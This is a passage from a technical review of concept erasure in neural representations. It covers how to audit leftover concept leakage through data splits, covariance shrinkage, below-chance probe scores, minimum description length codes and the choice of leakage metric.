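The gap between the first two rows is probably sampling error in the eraser. Each round of testing used roughly 93,000 images to fit the eraser and about 23,000 to train the attacker. For these sizes, the approximation behind the previous table predicts an attacker AUROC of 0.52 for a balanced attribute and 0.55 for one that 5% of images have. The prediction treats images as independent, but CelebA has about 20 images per person, so the true sampling error is larger. Sampling error could therefore account for the whole gap, and a larger fitting set should shrink it.

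The second and third rows use the same eraser and the same test people, so the remaining gap of more than 0.3 comes from the type of probe. LEACE does not target nonlinear differences between the classes, however many faces it is fitted to.

An auditor can check this explanation by refitting the eraser on a quarter of its data. If the best linear probe beats chance only because of sampling error, its advantage should roughly double, because it is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples used to fit the eraser. The neural network's score should barely change.

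### Covariance shrinkage and numerical precision

LEACE also needs to estimate the covariance of X for its whitening step. The sample covariance has no inverse if there are fewer examples than dimensions, and its inverse is unreliable if there are only slightly more. The usual remedy is shrinkage, which averages the sample covariance with a simpler matrix, such as a multiple of the identity. Lin, Wu and Jung (2026), in *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models*, use a common version called Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage when they erase personal identity from representations of EEG (electrical activity recorded at the scalp).

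Shrinkage doesn't weaken LEACE's guarantee on the fitting data, because any invertible whitening matrix leaves the class means of that data exactly equal. LEACE always subtracts some multiple of the estimated mean difference from each example, and the whitening matrix only affects the size of that multiple. Shrinkage therefore can't correct an error in the estimated mean difference.

Shrinkage can keep the eraser from damaging new examples. LEACE is meant to change X as little as possible, but when it is fitted without shrinkage to 1,000 normally distributed examples in 768 dimensions, the average squared change to a new example is about 4.3 times the minimum. On the fitting data, the same eraser's average squared change is below the minimum, so measuring distortion only on that data underestimates it.

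He and colleagues run all their eraser and covariance calculations in double precision, which has about 16 significant digits. Single precision has only about seven, which can distort the class means. Suppose a program averages 100,000 values near 1,000 by adding them up. As the total approaches 100 million, single-precision numbers are 8 apart, so adding 1,000.3 raises the total by only 1,000. The lost 0.3 may be the part that differs between the classes.

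AUROC exaggerates small numerical errors because it depends only on the order of the scores. If the optimiser stops with weights of one billionth instead of zero, the scores still rank the examples, and the AUROC may differ from 0.5. A better check of the code is to compare the class means of the fitting data, which should agree to many decimal places in double precision.

### Which data each step may use

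He and colleagues divide their data by person for CelebA and by patient for X-rays. With 1,000 people, they would set aside 200 for the final test in each of five rounds, then put 640 in group A and the other 160 in group B. They would hold back a tenth of each group for validation.

| Model | Trained on | Settings chosen on | Scored on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eraser | Group A (576 people) | – | – |
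| Linear check of the code | Group A (576 people) | – | The same 576 people |
| Probes for the task label W | Group A (576 people) | Group A (64 people) | Test group (200 people) |
| Probes for the concept C | Group B (144 people) | Group B (16 people) | Test group (200 people) |

The separate group B lets a linear probe learn the mean difference that the eraser missed. This setup also resembles a realistic attack, in which somebody knows the concept label for a few people and tries to infer it for others. However, splitting the data leaves a smaller sample for both the eraser and the attacker.

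Every quantity estimated from data must be assigned to one of these splits, including the means and standard deviations that rescale a probe's inputs. He et al. compute those for their attackers from group B's training data. If the custodian tunes the amount of shrinkage or the number of erased directions, that tuning should use group A's validation people. Detection thresholds need separate data for fitting and testing too. Samanta et al. set a threshold for a 1% false-positive rate on 8,192 validation inputs, then measured a rate of 1.09% on separate test inputs.

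Analysts can also fit their decisions to the test data. He et al. used 2,035 of the CelebA identities for exploration and didn't open the data for the other 8,142 until they had fixed their hypotheses and analysis plan.

Splitting the data by image instead of by person can overstate how much concept information survives erasure for people outside the fitting data, as the previous section explained. It can also understate how much survives, because the eraser's errors depend partly on which people are in the fitting data. If the test set contains other images of those people, equalising the class means of the fitting data also brings the test means closer together than it would for new people.

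More images per person do little to reduce this source of error. Suppose each person has 20 images with the same concept label, and half of the variance in each coordinate is between people. The sampling variance of a class mean is then 10.5 times what it would be for the same number of unrelated images, so a fitting set of 93,000 images would estimate the class means only as precisely as about 8,900 independent ones.

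Lin and colleagues show how much the choice of split can matter, although they studied stress prediction, not erasure. An earlier evaluation, on a dataset of 17 people, had recordings of the same people in both the training and test sets. It reported a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) of 0.90, but that was the best of four random splits, and the worst gave 0.67. When Lin and colleagues kept all of each person's recordings on the same side of the split, their three models scored between 0.43 and 0.50. Fourteen of the 17 people had the same stress label in all their recordings, so recognising the person was nearly enough to predict the label.

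### Scores below chance

A linear probe can score well below chance if the custodian fits the eraser to the probe's training and test data together. Suppose a fraction f of each class is in the training set. LEACE makes the class means equal in the combined data, so the differences in the two parts, D_train and D_test, must cancel:

f·D_train + (1 − f)·D_test = 0

With the usual 80–20 split, D_test = −4·D_train. If training examples with C = 1 are on average 0.05 higher on some coordinate than those with C = 0, then test examples with C = 1 are on average 0.20 lower than those with C = 0. The probe therefore learns a pattern from the training data that is reversed in the test data.

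This affects every linear probe that has a lower training loss than the best constant prediction. The gradient from the first section is −p(1 − p)D_train here, and cross-entropy is convex, so weights that lower the training loss must give positive training examples a higher average score than negative ones. On the test set, the same weights give positive examples a lower average score than negative ones.

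For a probe that scores people along D_train, with normally distributed classes, the AUROC is about

Φ(−√((d − 1)f/(2n(1 − f)p(1 − p))))

where n now counts the training and test examples together. With 10,000 examples, an 80–20 split, 768 dimensions and a balanced concept, this is 0.22. The result doesn't depend on how strongly X encoded the concept, and it would be the same if X were pure noise. Cross-validation doesn't average it away, because the reversal happens in every fold.

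Lin and colleagues may have encountered this artefact. They fitted LEACE to representations from three EEG models on each of four datasets, treating each person as a separate class, and then trained a linear classifier to identify people. They report that its accuracy fell to chance, but all twelve scores were below chance. On a dataset of 36 people, the classifier scored 0.0% for all three models, while random guessing would be right for about 47 of the 1,707 five-second segments (2.8%).

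Fitting the eraser to all the segments before splitting them for the classifier would produce this pattern. LEACE moves each person's overall mean to the common mean, so a person's training and test segments end up on opposite sides of it. The classifier learns to associate each person with the training side, so it nearly always assigns their test segments to someone else. A very low linear score also doesn't rule out nonlinear leakage. In another 36-person dataset, a small neural network still identified people with 56.4% accuracy for one model.

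An auditor who finds a score clearly below chance should check how the custodian fitted the eraser before interpreting the score. Reporting it as chance would hide the error.

### Iterative erasers and the choice of checkpoint

LEACE estimates one mean difference, but iterative erasers repeatedly train a classifier to predict C and edit the representations to weaken it. Each classifier can fit noise. In 5,376 dimensions, the most that Avitan and colleagues used, even a linear classifier could almost certainly fit random labels for all 7,200 of their training texts. An eraser that keeps going until its classifiers fail on the training data may remove directions that are unrelated to C but useful for the task.

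The MANCE method runs for 60 rounds and trains a new neural network on the edited training data every eight rounds. If the network has memorised some training labels, the gradients that guide the edits partly reflect those memorised labels, and the edits can hide the concept C better in the training data than in new examples.

The leakage test may not detect this. Avitan and colleagues fit the eraser on the training split, use the validation split only to decide when to stop training probes, and score the probes on the test split. The leakage probe must therefore learn from the training split, whose examples the eraser has already edited to defeat similar networks. An attacker with labels for new people might recover more information about the concept. An auditor could measure the difference by training one probe on the eraser's fitting data and another on the same number of new examples,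 then scoring both on the same test set.

Iterative erasers also let researchers choose among checkpoints, which are the representations after each round. Reporting the checkpoint whose test score is closest to chance favours rounds in which the probe happened to do badly. It also makes comparisons between methods uneven, because LEACE gets one score and an iterative method can get as many as 60. Avitan and colleagues limit how much accuracy on other concepts a checkpoint can lose. Relaxing that limit adds candidates, so the reported leakage in any one setting can only stay the same or fall.

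The selection is too weak to explain their main result. With a limit of five percentage points, LEACE left an average leak of 18.6 points across 39 text settings, while their best method averaged 0.0 across the 38 settings in which it stayed within the limit. But selection does matter when distinguishing a leak of zero from one of one or two points. Their best method's average absolute difference from the baseline was 0.1 points. If a probe guesses at random between two equally common classes, sampling error alone gives an average absolute difference of about 0.8 points on 2,400 test examples. The much lower figure of 0.1 therefore suggests either that selection removed most of the noise or that many probes guessed the majority class every time.

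### Fixed releases and future data

A hospital that erases chest tubes from future X-rays will apply a fixed eraser to patients who weren't in its fitting data. The remaining mean difference applies to all of these patients, so the audit should use patients the eraser wasn't fitted to. After the audit, the hospital can refit the eraser on all its labelled data. If this adds 25% more examples, the remaining squared mean difference falls by a fifth, so the audit will have slightly overstated the refitted eraser's linear leak.

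This assumes that future patients come from the same population. If the direction of the mean difference changes at another hospital, more data from the first one won't remove the error. An auditor who expects such a change should put entire hospitals in the test set.

A custodian who publishes a fixed set of representations and has concept labels for all of them can instead fit LEACE to the released examples. The class means are then equal among those examples, with no sampling error. The guarantee still covers only linear classifiers. In the chest X-ray study, fitting the eraser to the released images only lowered a neural network's AUROC among patients with the same diagnosis from 0.771 to 0.740.

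Exact equality can also help an attacker who already knows some of the labels. If the attacker knows that the custodian fitted the eraser to the whole release, they can train a linear probe on the known labels and reverse its predictions for the remaining people, turning a below-chance AUROC of 0.22 into 0.78. This works because the eraser's fit also used the remaining people's labels.

If only one label is missing, the attacker can simply try both values and see which one makes the class means equal. More generally, the released data satisfy

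Σ Cᵢ(X'ᵢ − m) = 0

where the sum runs over all released examples and m is their average. For 768-dimensional representations, this usually amounts to 767 independent equations. An attacker who knows all but 767 of the labels can generally solve for every missing one, even if the original representations contained no information about the concept. He and colleagues left their attacker's labelled patients out of the fixed-release fit, so their experiment did not test this attack.

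Adding noise to the released vectors would make the equations inexact. Fitting the eraser to people outside the release would remove this source of information but bring back the sampling error. The sampling error may be the smaller risk for a custodian who expects attackers to know many of the labels.

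## Description length: how easily the concept can still be learned

An attacker with 1,000 labelled examples usually learns less from X' than one with 100,000, but an ordinary probe score reflects only one training-set size. Two representations can therefore have the same probe accuracy after 100,000 labels even if a probe needs only 500 to learn the concept from one of them. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure that distinguishes them, the number of bits needed to send the concept labels to someone who already has the representations.

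### Sending the labels through a probe

Suppose Alice has every representation and its concept label, Bob has only the representations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe, and it gives the true label probability p, a suitable code can send that label in −log₂ p bits. A label takes 1 bit if the probe gives it a probability of 50%, and 0.15 bits if the probability is 90%.

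Bob has no trained probe at the start, so the two of them train one as they go. They agree in advance on the type of probe, its starting weights, the training procedure and a series of block ends t₁ < t₂ < … < t_S = n. Alice sends the first t₁ labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of values C can take. She and Bob then train identical probes on those labels, and she uses hers to send the second block. They retrain on both blocks before she sends the third, and so on. The total is the online codelength:

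L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ Σⱼ log₂ pᵢ(cⱼ|x'ⱼ)

Here pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels, i runs from 1 to S − 1, and j runs over the next block, from tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁.

Take 1,000 labels of a balanced two-valued concept, with block ends at 100, 200, 400 and 1,000:

| Labels sent | Labels the probe has trained on | Bits per label | Cost of the block (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | None | 1.00 | 100 |
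| 101–200 | 100 | 0.95 | 95 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.85 | 170 |
| 401–1,000 | 400 | 0.75 | 450 |

The total is 815 bits. A uniform code, which uses 1 bit per label, would take 1,000 bits. Compression is the uniform code's length divided by the total, here 1.23.

The third column is the probe's learning curve. The number of bits each block takes is the height of that curve times the width of the block, so the codelength is the area under the curve, much like the area that Quirke and Belrose used to judge QLEACE. Suppose another representation leads to the same final probe but needs more labels to get there, so that the four blocks take 1, 1, 0.98 and 0.90 bits per label. Its codelength is 936 bits and its compression only 1.07.

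Voita and Titov also split the codelength into a data part and a model part. Suppose a probe trained on all 1,000 labels has a cross-entropy of 0.70 bits per label. If Bob had started with that probe, Alice could have sent all the labels in 700 bits. The other 115 bits are the model part, which Alice had to send because Bob was still learning the probe. For the second representation, the model part is 236 bits. The final cross-entropy should be measured on held-out examples, because a probe that has memorised its training labels would make nearly the whole codelength look like the model part.

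In the online code, Alice sends each label before any probe trains on it, so the codelength, unlike an ordinary training score, measures how well the probes predict labels they haven't seen. If the examples are independent, the expected codelength is at least n·H(C|X'), as Voita and Titov point out. On average, the saving per label compared with the entropy of the labels is therefore a lower bound on the mutual information.

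A large saving is also unlikely to arise by chance. If the labels are fair coin flips unrelated to X', the probability that any such code saves k bits or more is at most 2⁻ᵏ, because the probabilities a code gives to all possible label sequences can't add up to more than 1. For a saving of 20 bits or more, that is less than one in a million.

### The variational code

Alice could instead send the probe itself and then use it to send the labels. Sending every weight at full precision would be very wasteful, so the variational code replaces each weight with a probability distribution. Alice and Bob agree on a prior α over the weights, training produces a distribution β, and the length is

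KL(β‖α) − E_β[Σⱼ log₂ p(cⱼ|x'ⱼ)]

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far β has moved from the prior and gives the code length of the model. The second is the average code length of the labels. Weights that don't need to be precise take few bits to encode, and a prior weighted toward zero removes unnecessary neurons during training.

Voita and Titov compared the two codes on the language model ELMo and found that they agreed closely. This surprised them because earlier work on images had found that variational codes compressed much worse. The variational code has the advantage of showing how large a probe the task needs, but it requires a special kind of network and loss. The erasure studies below report the online code, which reuses an ordinary probe.

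### Rare concepts compress without any leak

Compression against the uniform code is misleading when one value of C is more common than the other. If 10% of examples are positive, the labels have an entropy of 0.47 bits each. Alice can reach that cost by telling Bob how common positives are, without a probe or any representations. Compression is then about 2.1, even if X' reveals nothing. For the chest tubes in CANDID-PTX, it would be about 2.6. (Accuracy has a similar problem with rare concepts.)

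Replacing the uniform code with a label-only code as the baseline fixes this. Alice and Bob then predict each block from the label frequencies in the blocks before it. The baseline should use the same blocks as the probe, because the first block takes many bits in both codes. With 1,000 labels, 10% of them positive, and the block ends used above, the first 100 labels take 100 bits instead of 47, which brings the label-only code to about 525 bits instead of 469. A probe that also needs 525 bits gains nothing from the representations, even though its compression against the uniform code would be 1.9.

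Another option is to balance the data, as Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) did in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* by keeping all examples of the rarer class and an equal number of the more common one. This makes the uniform code a fair baseline, but the result describes a balanced population, and balancing discards labels that the probe could have learned from.

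### Debiased models that made the bias easier to learn

Mendelson and Belinkov studied models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. In the standard training sets, when every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, the second usually follows. Models learn this shortcut and fail on pairs where it gives the wrong answer. Several debiasing methods train a weak model to capture the shortcut, then train the main model to focus on the examples the weak model gets wrong.

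One study trained linear probes to predict from BERT's representation of a sentence pair whether all the words overlapped, and measured compression with the online code. On MNLI, the ordinary fine-tuned model had a compression of 3.2, while the eight debiased versions had compressions between 3.6 and 4.9, so the overlap had become easier to learn. Yet the debiased models scored between 53% and 75% on test pairs designed to make relying on word overlap fail, up from 39% for the ordinary model. Strengthening one of the debiasing methods raised compression further.

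The pattern has exceptions. On another dataset, SNLI, two of the seven debiased models had lower compression than the ordinary one. For negation words on MNLI, the correlation between compression and robustness was slightly negative, though with only seven models this means little. Still, the overall result rules out using a model's improved predictions as evidence that its representations have lost the concept. It doesn't count against any eraser, because none of these debiasing methods was meant to erase anything from the representation.

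The absolute compression values may be too high. A BERT model with random weights had a compression of 1.4 for overlap, with a probe accuracy of about 60%. A calibrated probe with 60% accuracy on a balanced concept has a loss of at least 0.8 bits per label, which limits compression to 1.25 even if learning the probe adds nothing to the code length. One possible explanation is that the uniform code was measured in bits and the probe's loss in nats, which would give a probe at chance a compression of 1/ln 2, or 1.44. This would inflate all the values by the same factor, so models could still be compared with each other. The random-weight model's compression is a better baseline than 1.

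### Codes longer than the labels themselves

*Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) uses codelength to evaluate its adversarial method, AdS, on eight datasets, treating a longer code for the concept as better erasure. On DIAL, where the concept is race, the codelength was 176.2 kilobits when BERT was fine-tuned for sentiment without an adversary and 290.6 kilobits with AdS. The probe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 81.7% to 58.2%, compared with about 50% for random guesses.

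Both measures moved in the expected direction, but the codelengths are oddly long. The training set has about 166,000 binary labels, so the uniform code, which ignores the representations, needs only 1 bit per label, or 166 kilobits. Even before AdS, when a probe could predict race quite well, the probe's code was slightly longer than that. After AdS, it used 1.75 bits per label, and the code was longer than the uniform one on all eight datasets.

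As with the classifier bound, this happens when a probe is confidently wrong. A probe that guesses at random but gives every guess a probability of 90% uses 1.74 bits per label on average. Such a long code therefore reflects overconfidence as well as erasure. Very small early blocks contribute, but they are probably not the main cause. Probes trained on 6.25% of the data or less code only an eighth of the labels. If all the other labels took 1 bit each, these would have to take 7 bits each to bring the average to 1.75. The probes were scikit-learn networks with default settings, which don't stop early when performance on held-out data gets worse.

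More recent results have the same problem. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) introduced LEOPARD, an eraser that projects representations onto a smaller subspace. The user sets the subspace's number of dimensions, or rank, and LEOPARD chooses the subspace to make the class distributions as similar as possible, as measured by a kernel-based distance. A "cascaded" version applies a form of LEACE first. The table gives some of the paper's results for gender in Bias in Bios. The codelengths cover 100,000 biographies, so dividing kilobits by 100 gives bits per label.

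| Representation | Gender accuracy | Codelength (kilobits) | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 99.4% | 2.7 | 80.0% |
| LEACE | 98.6% | 15.7 | 79.8% |
| LEOPARD, rank 450 | 92.8% | 110.7 | 78.6% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 236.9 | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 211.8 | 51.4% |
| Cascaded LEOPARD, rank 150 | 55.9% | 192.2 | 65.5% |
| Cascaded LEOPARD, rank 50 | 54.1% | 193.5 | 54.1% |
| No representation | 53.5% | About 100 | 33.5% |

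Codelength is most useful in cases like the first two rows, where LEACE barely changed the accuracy of a nonlinear probe (99.4% versus 98.6%) but made the code almost six times as long. Gender was still present but had become harder to learn, which the accuracies alone would hardly reveal.

When erasure is nearly complete, codelength and accuracy rank the three methods in opposite orders. FaRM has the longest code, followed by KRaM and then LEOPARD at rank 50, but FaRM also has the highest accuracy. Saillenfest and Lemberger conclude that FaRM and KRaM are ahead on codelength, but all three codes are about twice as long as one that ignores the representation. Accuracy is the better guide here. The test set has roughly 100,000 biographies, so the standard error is under 0.2 points, and FaRM's 58.8% is clear evidence that concept information remains.

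When cascaded LEOPARD is applied to word vectors, lowering the rank from 75 to 25 reduces the codelength from 34.1 to 25.9 kilobits. Probe accuracy is at chance at both ranks (50.7% and 50.1%), so gender does not seem to have become easier to learn, as a shorter code would normally suggest. Both codes are again too long, since the labels take at most about 17 kilobits to send. The code probably gets shorter because a probe with 25 inputs has fewer weights for memorising labels and so makes fewer confident mistakes.

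Auditors can prevent most of this. Before each block, Alice and Bob can set aside some of the labels already sent, use them to decide when to stop training, and calibrate the probe's probabilities on them. Bob can repeat every step, so the code remains valid. They can also average the probability that the probe's code gives to the whole sequence of labels with the one that the label-only code gives. The length of the combined code is

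−log₂(½·2^(−L₁) + ½·2^(−L₂))

where L₁ and L₂ are the lengths of the two codes. This is never more than 1 bit longer than the shorter of them. On DIAL, it would have limited the code after AdS to about 166 kilobits, and the result would have been "no compression". That is less impressive than 290.6, but it is an accurate description of what those probes achieved.

### Probe settings, blocks and sample size

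Voita and Titov argue that codelength is more stable than accuracy. They tested ten probe settings, all networks with one or two hidden layers, on two sets of labels for the same words: real parts of speech and the random control labels of Hewitt and Liang. The control labels always had the longer code, but which labels had the higher accuracy depended on the setting. They also compared two layers of ELMo using five random seeds. The first layer had the higher accuracy with one seed (97.48% against 97.31%) and the lower accuracy with another (97.38% against 97.48%). The codelengths differed clearly with every seed, at about 96 and 115 kilobits.

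These were intact representations with strong signals, and the codes compared often differed in length by a factor of two. After erasure, differences are much smaller and can come from the probe's errors. The result also depends on the probe family. In the one-number example, logistic regression can compress the labels only if X'² is an input. With that input, 10,000 labels take roughly 8,700 bits. With enough labels, the saving per label approaches the family's V-information.

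The block schedule changes the result even when the data and the probe stay the same. In the 1,000-label example, if the block end at 200 is removed, the probe trained on 100 labels has to code the next 300, and the total rises from 815 to 835 bits. If the first block contains 400 labels, the total is 850. Voita and Titov end their blocks at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on up to 100% of the data, so with 10,000 training examples the first probe would learn from ten. Mendelson and Belinkov, who had smaller datasets, started at 2% because the earliest stages of training were unstable. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) codes every label with a probe trained on all earlier examples. This is practical for its short lists of explanation scores, but much less so for a neural network on 768 coordinates. Codelengths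 from different schedules aren't comparable. An auditor should also repeat the calculation with the examples in several random orders, since the early blocks depend on which examples come first.

Sample size has a larger effect. Total codelength grows with the number of labels, so comparisons between datasets need a rate such as bits per label, which Sun and colleagues report. That rate still depends on the amount of data. The earlier example had a logistic regression with 768 weights and a leak of 0.05 bits per label. After the probe has trained on m labels, estimation error adds about 768/(2m ln 2) bits to the codelength of each new label. If the next block also contains m labels, the error adds about 554 bits over the whole block, whatever m is.

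With 10,000 labels, the last and largest block has 5,000. The leak shortens the code for that block by 250 bits, but estimation error adds 554, so the code is longer than the baseline. With a million labels, the last block has 500,000, and the leak saves 25,000 bits while estimation error still adds 554. Only the larger dataset gives any compression, even though the representation and the probe family are the same. Regularisation would reduce the estimation error and make the leak detectable in smaller datasets, though not arbitrarily small ones.

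### Whether a long code means that the information is gone

The comparison with control labels shows most clearly that a representation can determine a label completely without making it easy to learn. ELMo's lowest layer gives a word the same vector wherever it appears. A control label depends only on the word, so the vector determines it completely. The real part of speech also depends on context, which this layer doesn't encode, so the vector leaves some uncertainty about it. Probes were accordingly more accurate on the control labels (96.3% against 93.7%), but sending those labels took 302 kilobits, compared with 173 for the real ones, because the probes needed many examples to learn an arbitrary label for each word.

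Voita and Titov say that codelength, not accuracy, is the correct measure in this case, because they want to know how the representation is organised. For a leakage audit, accuracy is the correct measure, because an attacker with the same training set would predict the control labels more accurately. A custodian who relied on their longer code would have protected the wrong attribute.

A code clearly shorter than the label-only baseline is good evidence that concept information survived the erasure. A code about as long as the baseline shows that the representation didn't help this probe family compress this many labels. The concept may be absent, the probe family may be unsuitable, or the dataset may be too small. An eraser can also lengthen the code without removing any information, for example by scaling down a coordinate that carries information about the concept.

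The code lengths of the individual blocks help separate these cases. If they are still falling at the end, the probe would probably recover more of the concept with more labels, and the total understates the eventual leak. If they stay level with the baseline throughout, a planted signal can show whether the probe would have detected a leak.

The per-block losses are also easier to apply to a particular attacker than their total. In the 1,000-label example, an attacker with 200 labels has a loss of 0.85 bits on each new person, and one with all 1,000 has a loss of 0.70 bits. The total of 815 bits includes the early blocks, when the probe had seen few labels or none, and an attacker who already has 1,000 labels is past that stage.

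## Which number to report

After choosing a probe and splitting the data, the auditor has to turn the probe's predictions into a score. Whether the audit finds a leak can depend on which score they choose.

Suppose only one direction of X' carries information about the concept, and both classes are normally distributed along it, with a standard deviation of 1 and means 1 apart. The table shows the scores of the best possible reader, first when half of all examples have C = 1 (the positives) and then when 10% do.

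| Score | Value with no leak | 50% positives | 10% positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy above the majority baseline | 0 points | 19.1 points | 0.13 points |
| Balanced accuracy, threshold chosen for balanced accuracy | 50% | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| Balanced accuracy, threshold chosen for accuracy | 50% | 69.1% | 52.1% |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.760 | 0.760 |
| Cross-entropy reduction | 0 bits | 0.161 bits | 0.062 bits |

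The leak barely changes accuracy when positives are rare. To maximise accuracy, the reader should guess "positive" only for values more than 2.70 above the mean of the negatives, because below that point a negative is more likely. Only 0.76% of examples lie above it, so accuracy is 90.13%, compared with a majority baseline of 90%. Accuracy equal to the baseline can therefore mean either that X' contains no information about C or that the information is too weak to change the best guess for any example.

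Balanced accuracy averages the accuracies for the two classes, so it doesn't depend on how common positives are in the test set. It does depend on the probe's threshold, which usually reflects how common positives were in the training set. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) reports leakage as twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, using a probe trained without class weights, and counts erasure as strong if leakage is below 10%. The example with 10% positives would score 4% and pass. With equal class weights in training, it would score 38% and fail. The problem is smaller on the paper's datasets, where the rarer concept value makes up at least 26% of the training examples. At 26%, the same leak would score 23% without class weights.

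AUROC needs no threshold and doesn't change with the share of positives, but it doesn't measure how often an attacker would be right about the people they flag. If 10% of people have the concept, an attacker who flags everyone scoring above 2.70 is right 59% of the time. If 1% have it, the same attacker is right 11% of the time. The AUROC is 0.76 in both cases. AUROC can also be close to chance when a few people are completely exposed. If X' ranks 1% of the positives above everyone else and carries no information about the other positives, the AUROC is only 0.505.

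The cross-entropy reduction is the classifier bound on mutual information, and zero means that the probe's probabilities are no better than the base rate. It can't exceed the entropy of C, which is 1 bit for a balanced concept and 0.47 bits when 10% of examples are positive. Dividing by this limit makes the two cases easier to compare, and shows that the probe removes 16% of the uncertainty in one and 13% in the other. Like AUROC, this score can be low even when a few people are still exposed, and an overconfident probe can lower it. Codelength also includes the bits needed to learn the probe.

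### The share of the original leak that remains

He and colleagues also report retention, the leakage after erasure divided by the leakage before it. They measure leakage as AUROC minus 0.5 among images with the same task label. LEACE left 91.5% to 97.3% of the original leakage on CelebA, depending on the image model. For chest tubes and the X-ray model RAD-DINO, the AUROC fell from 0.870 to 0.771, so retention was 73%.

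A retention figure means little unless the auditor names the score used to compute it. Suppose the class means in the example with 10% positives were 3 standard deviations apart before erasure and are 1 apart afterwards. For the best possible reader, this edit retains 2% of the leakage measured by accuracy, 18% measured in bits, 44% measured by balanced accuracy with the best threshold, and 54% measured by AUROC.

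Retention also doesn't show how large the leak was before erasure. If the raw AUROC is 0.55, 73% retention leaves 0.537, which may be tolerable, whereas 0.771 probably isn't. If the raw AUROC is only 0.52 and each measurement has a standard error of 0.01, the ratio is mostly noise. A probe that reads X badly makes the denominator too small, and retention can then exceed 100% even though the eraser added no information. It is safest to report retention alongside the raw and erased scores.

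### Linear scores when the class means are equal

A linear score can have an AUROC above 0.5 even when linear guardedness holds. Suppose X' is always 0 when C = 0. When C = 1, X' is −1 for 90% of people and 9 for the other 10%. Both classes have a mean of 0, so a fully trained logistic regression has a slope of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. But the linear score −X' has an AUROC of 0.9, because it ranks a random positive above a random negative 90% of the time.

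As He and colleagues point out, linear guardedness limits expected loss but not ranking. On new data, sampling error gives the logistic regression a small slope. In this example, a tiny negative slope produces an AUROC of 0.9 and a tiny positive slope produces 0.1, although the class means are almost equal in both cases. An auditor checking linear guardedness should therefore use the cross-entropy reduction, which stays close to zero for such small slopes. AUROC is more useful for a privacy audit, because an attacker can exploit the ranking whatever difference between the classes produces it.

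### Scores below the baseline

An AUROC of 0.1 indicates as much concept information as one of 0.9, because reversing the ranking turns one into the other. An eraser that edits too strongly can cause such a reversal. Suppose the class means are −1 and 1, with a standard deviation of 1, and the eraser moves each class 1.5 units toward the other. The means are now 0.5 and −0.5, so the classes have swapped sides. A classifier trained before the edit is right only 31% of the time, but one trained afterward is right 69% of the time, because the edit itself now separates the classes.

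Avitan and colleagues measure leakage as the probe's accuracy minus the floor, which is the accuracy of always guessing the majority class. They use the absolute difference to choose the best version of an erasure, because accuracy far above or far below the floor is bad. They also report the sign, which shows whether the eraser has gone too far.

Averages of signed differences need care because positive and negative values cancel. INLP (iterative nullspace projection), one of the erasers in their comparison, repeatedly trains a linear classifier and removes the direction it uses. Across 39 text settings, INLP's average absolute difference was 16.0 points, but its average signed difference was 13.7. If both figures describe the same probes, some probes fell below the floor, by a total of about 45 points.

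A probe can detect real differences between the classes and still score below the majority baseline, as the nearest-neighbour probe does on DIAL-Sentiment. A score below the baseline can also mean that the classes have swapped sides. Balanced accuracy and AUROC help to tell these cases apart. Both fall below chance if the rule is reversed, but they can stay above chance if the probe guesses the rarer class too often.

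### Leakage within a damage budget

An eraser that replaces every vector with zeros removes all concept information, along with everything the task needs. Avitan and colleagues therefore measure leakage subject to a limit on damage. For each concept they erase, they choose a control concept that should survive, such as profession when erasing gender, or helpfulness when erasing the safety of a response. They train probes for the control concept before and after erasure and define damage as the drop in accuracy, counting any improvement as zero.

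They then set budgets of 1, 3, 5 and 10 percentage points. For each budget, they report the version of the erasure with the least leakage within it. In some settings, a method has no version within the budget, so they also report coverage, the number of settings in which the method has at least one. They warn that a low average leakage over a few covered settings is weaker evidence than the same average over all settings.

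Their results show why coverage matters. To test whether MANCE benefits from staying close to natural representations, they built a variant without that constraint, called AmbCE++. Its average leak was 5.7 points over 20 settings with a budget of 1 point, and 9.8 points over 30 settings with a budget of 3 points. Since a looser budget can't raise the reported leak in any one setting, the increase must come from the ten settings that the smaller budget excluded, which would have to leak about 18 points on average.

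The figures for Obliviator are harder to interpret because two tables report different average leaks at a budget of 1 point. One gives 0.0 points over 13 covered settings. The other gives 4.3 points and counts all 39 settings as covered, with 13 at chance. The first table may have averaged only the settings where Obliviator had already reached chance, in which case the other 26 leaked about 6.5 points on average. An auditor can avoid this problem by comparing two methods only on settings that both cover, or by assigning the raw leakage to any setting where a method exceeds the budget.

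The budget covers only the control concepts that someone measured, as Avitan and colleagues acknowledge. On CelebA, they average the damage over five control attributes, so an eraser could lower accuracy on one attribute by 5 points and stay within a 1-point budget. A 1-point budget is also close to the noise. If the probes before and after erasure disagree on a tenth of the 2,400 test texts, the measured damage has a standard error of about 0.65 points.

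Their leakage score is less suitable for rare concepts. They count a setting as "at chance" when accuracy is within 0.5 points of the floor, which would include the example with 10% positives despite its AUROC of 0.76. This especially affects the CelebA results, because six of the 40 attributes appear in fewer than 5% of images, by He and colleagues' count. With 5% positives, the leak in the example would raise accuracy by only about 0.01 points.

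### Scores that need no trained probe

Levy and colleagues argue that auditors should also use indicator tasks, which examine the vectors directly, usually through their similarities, without training a classifier. Two of these tasks, based on word associations and nearest neighbours, still showed gender bias after RLACE had reduced a linear probe's accuracy to chance.

In a second experiment, probes and an indicator task ranked two erasers in opposite orders. Levy and colleagues extended INLP in two ways to remove grammatical features such as tense, number and person from word vectors in English, Spanish and Hebrew. The "regressive" version edits the vectors after handling each feature, so later steps work on the edited vectors. The "non-regressive" version calculates all the edits from the original vectors and applies them together at the end.

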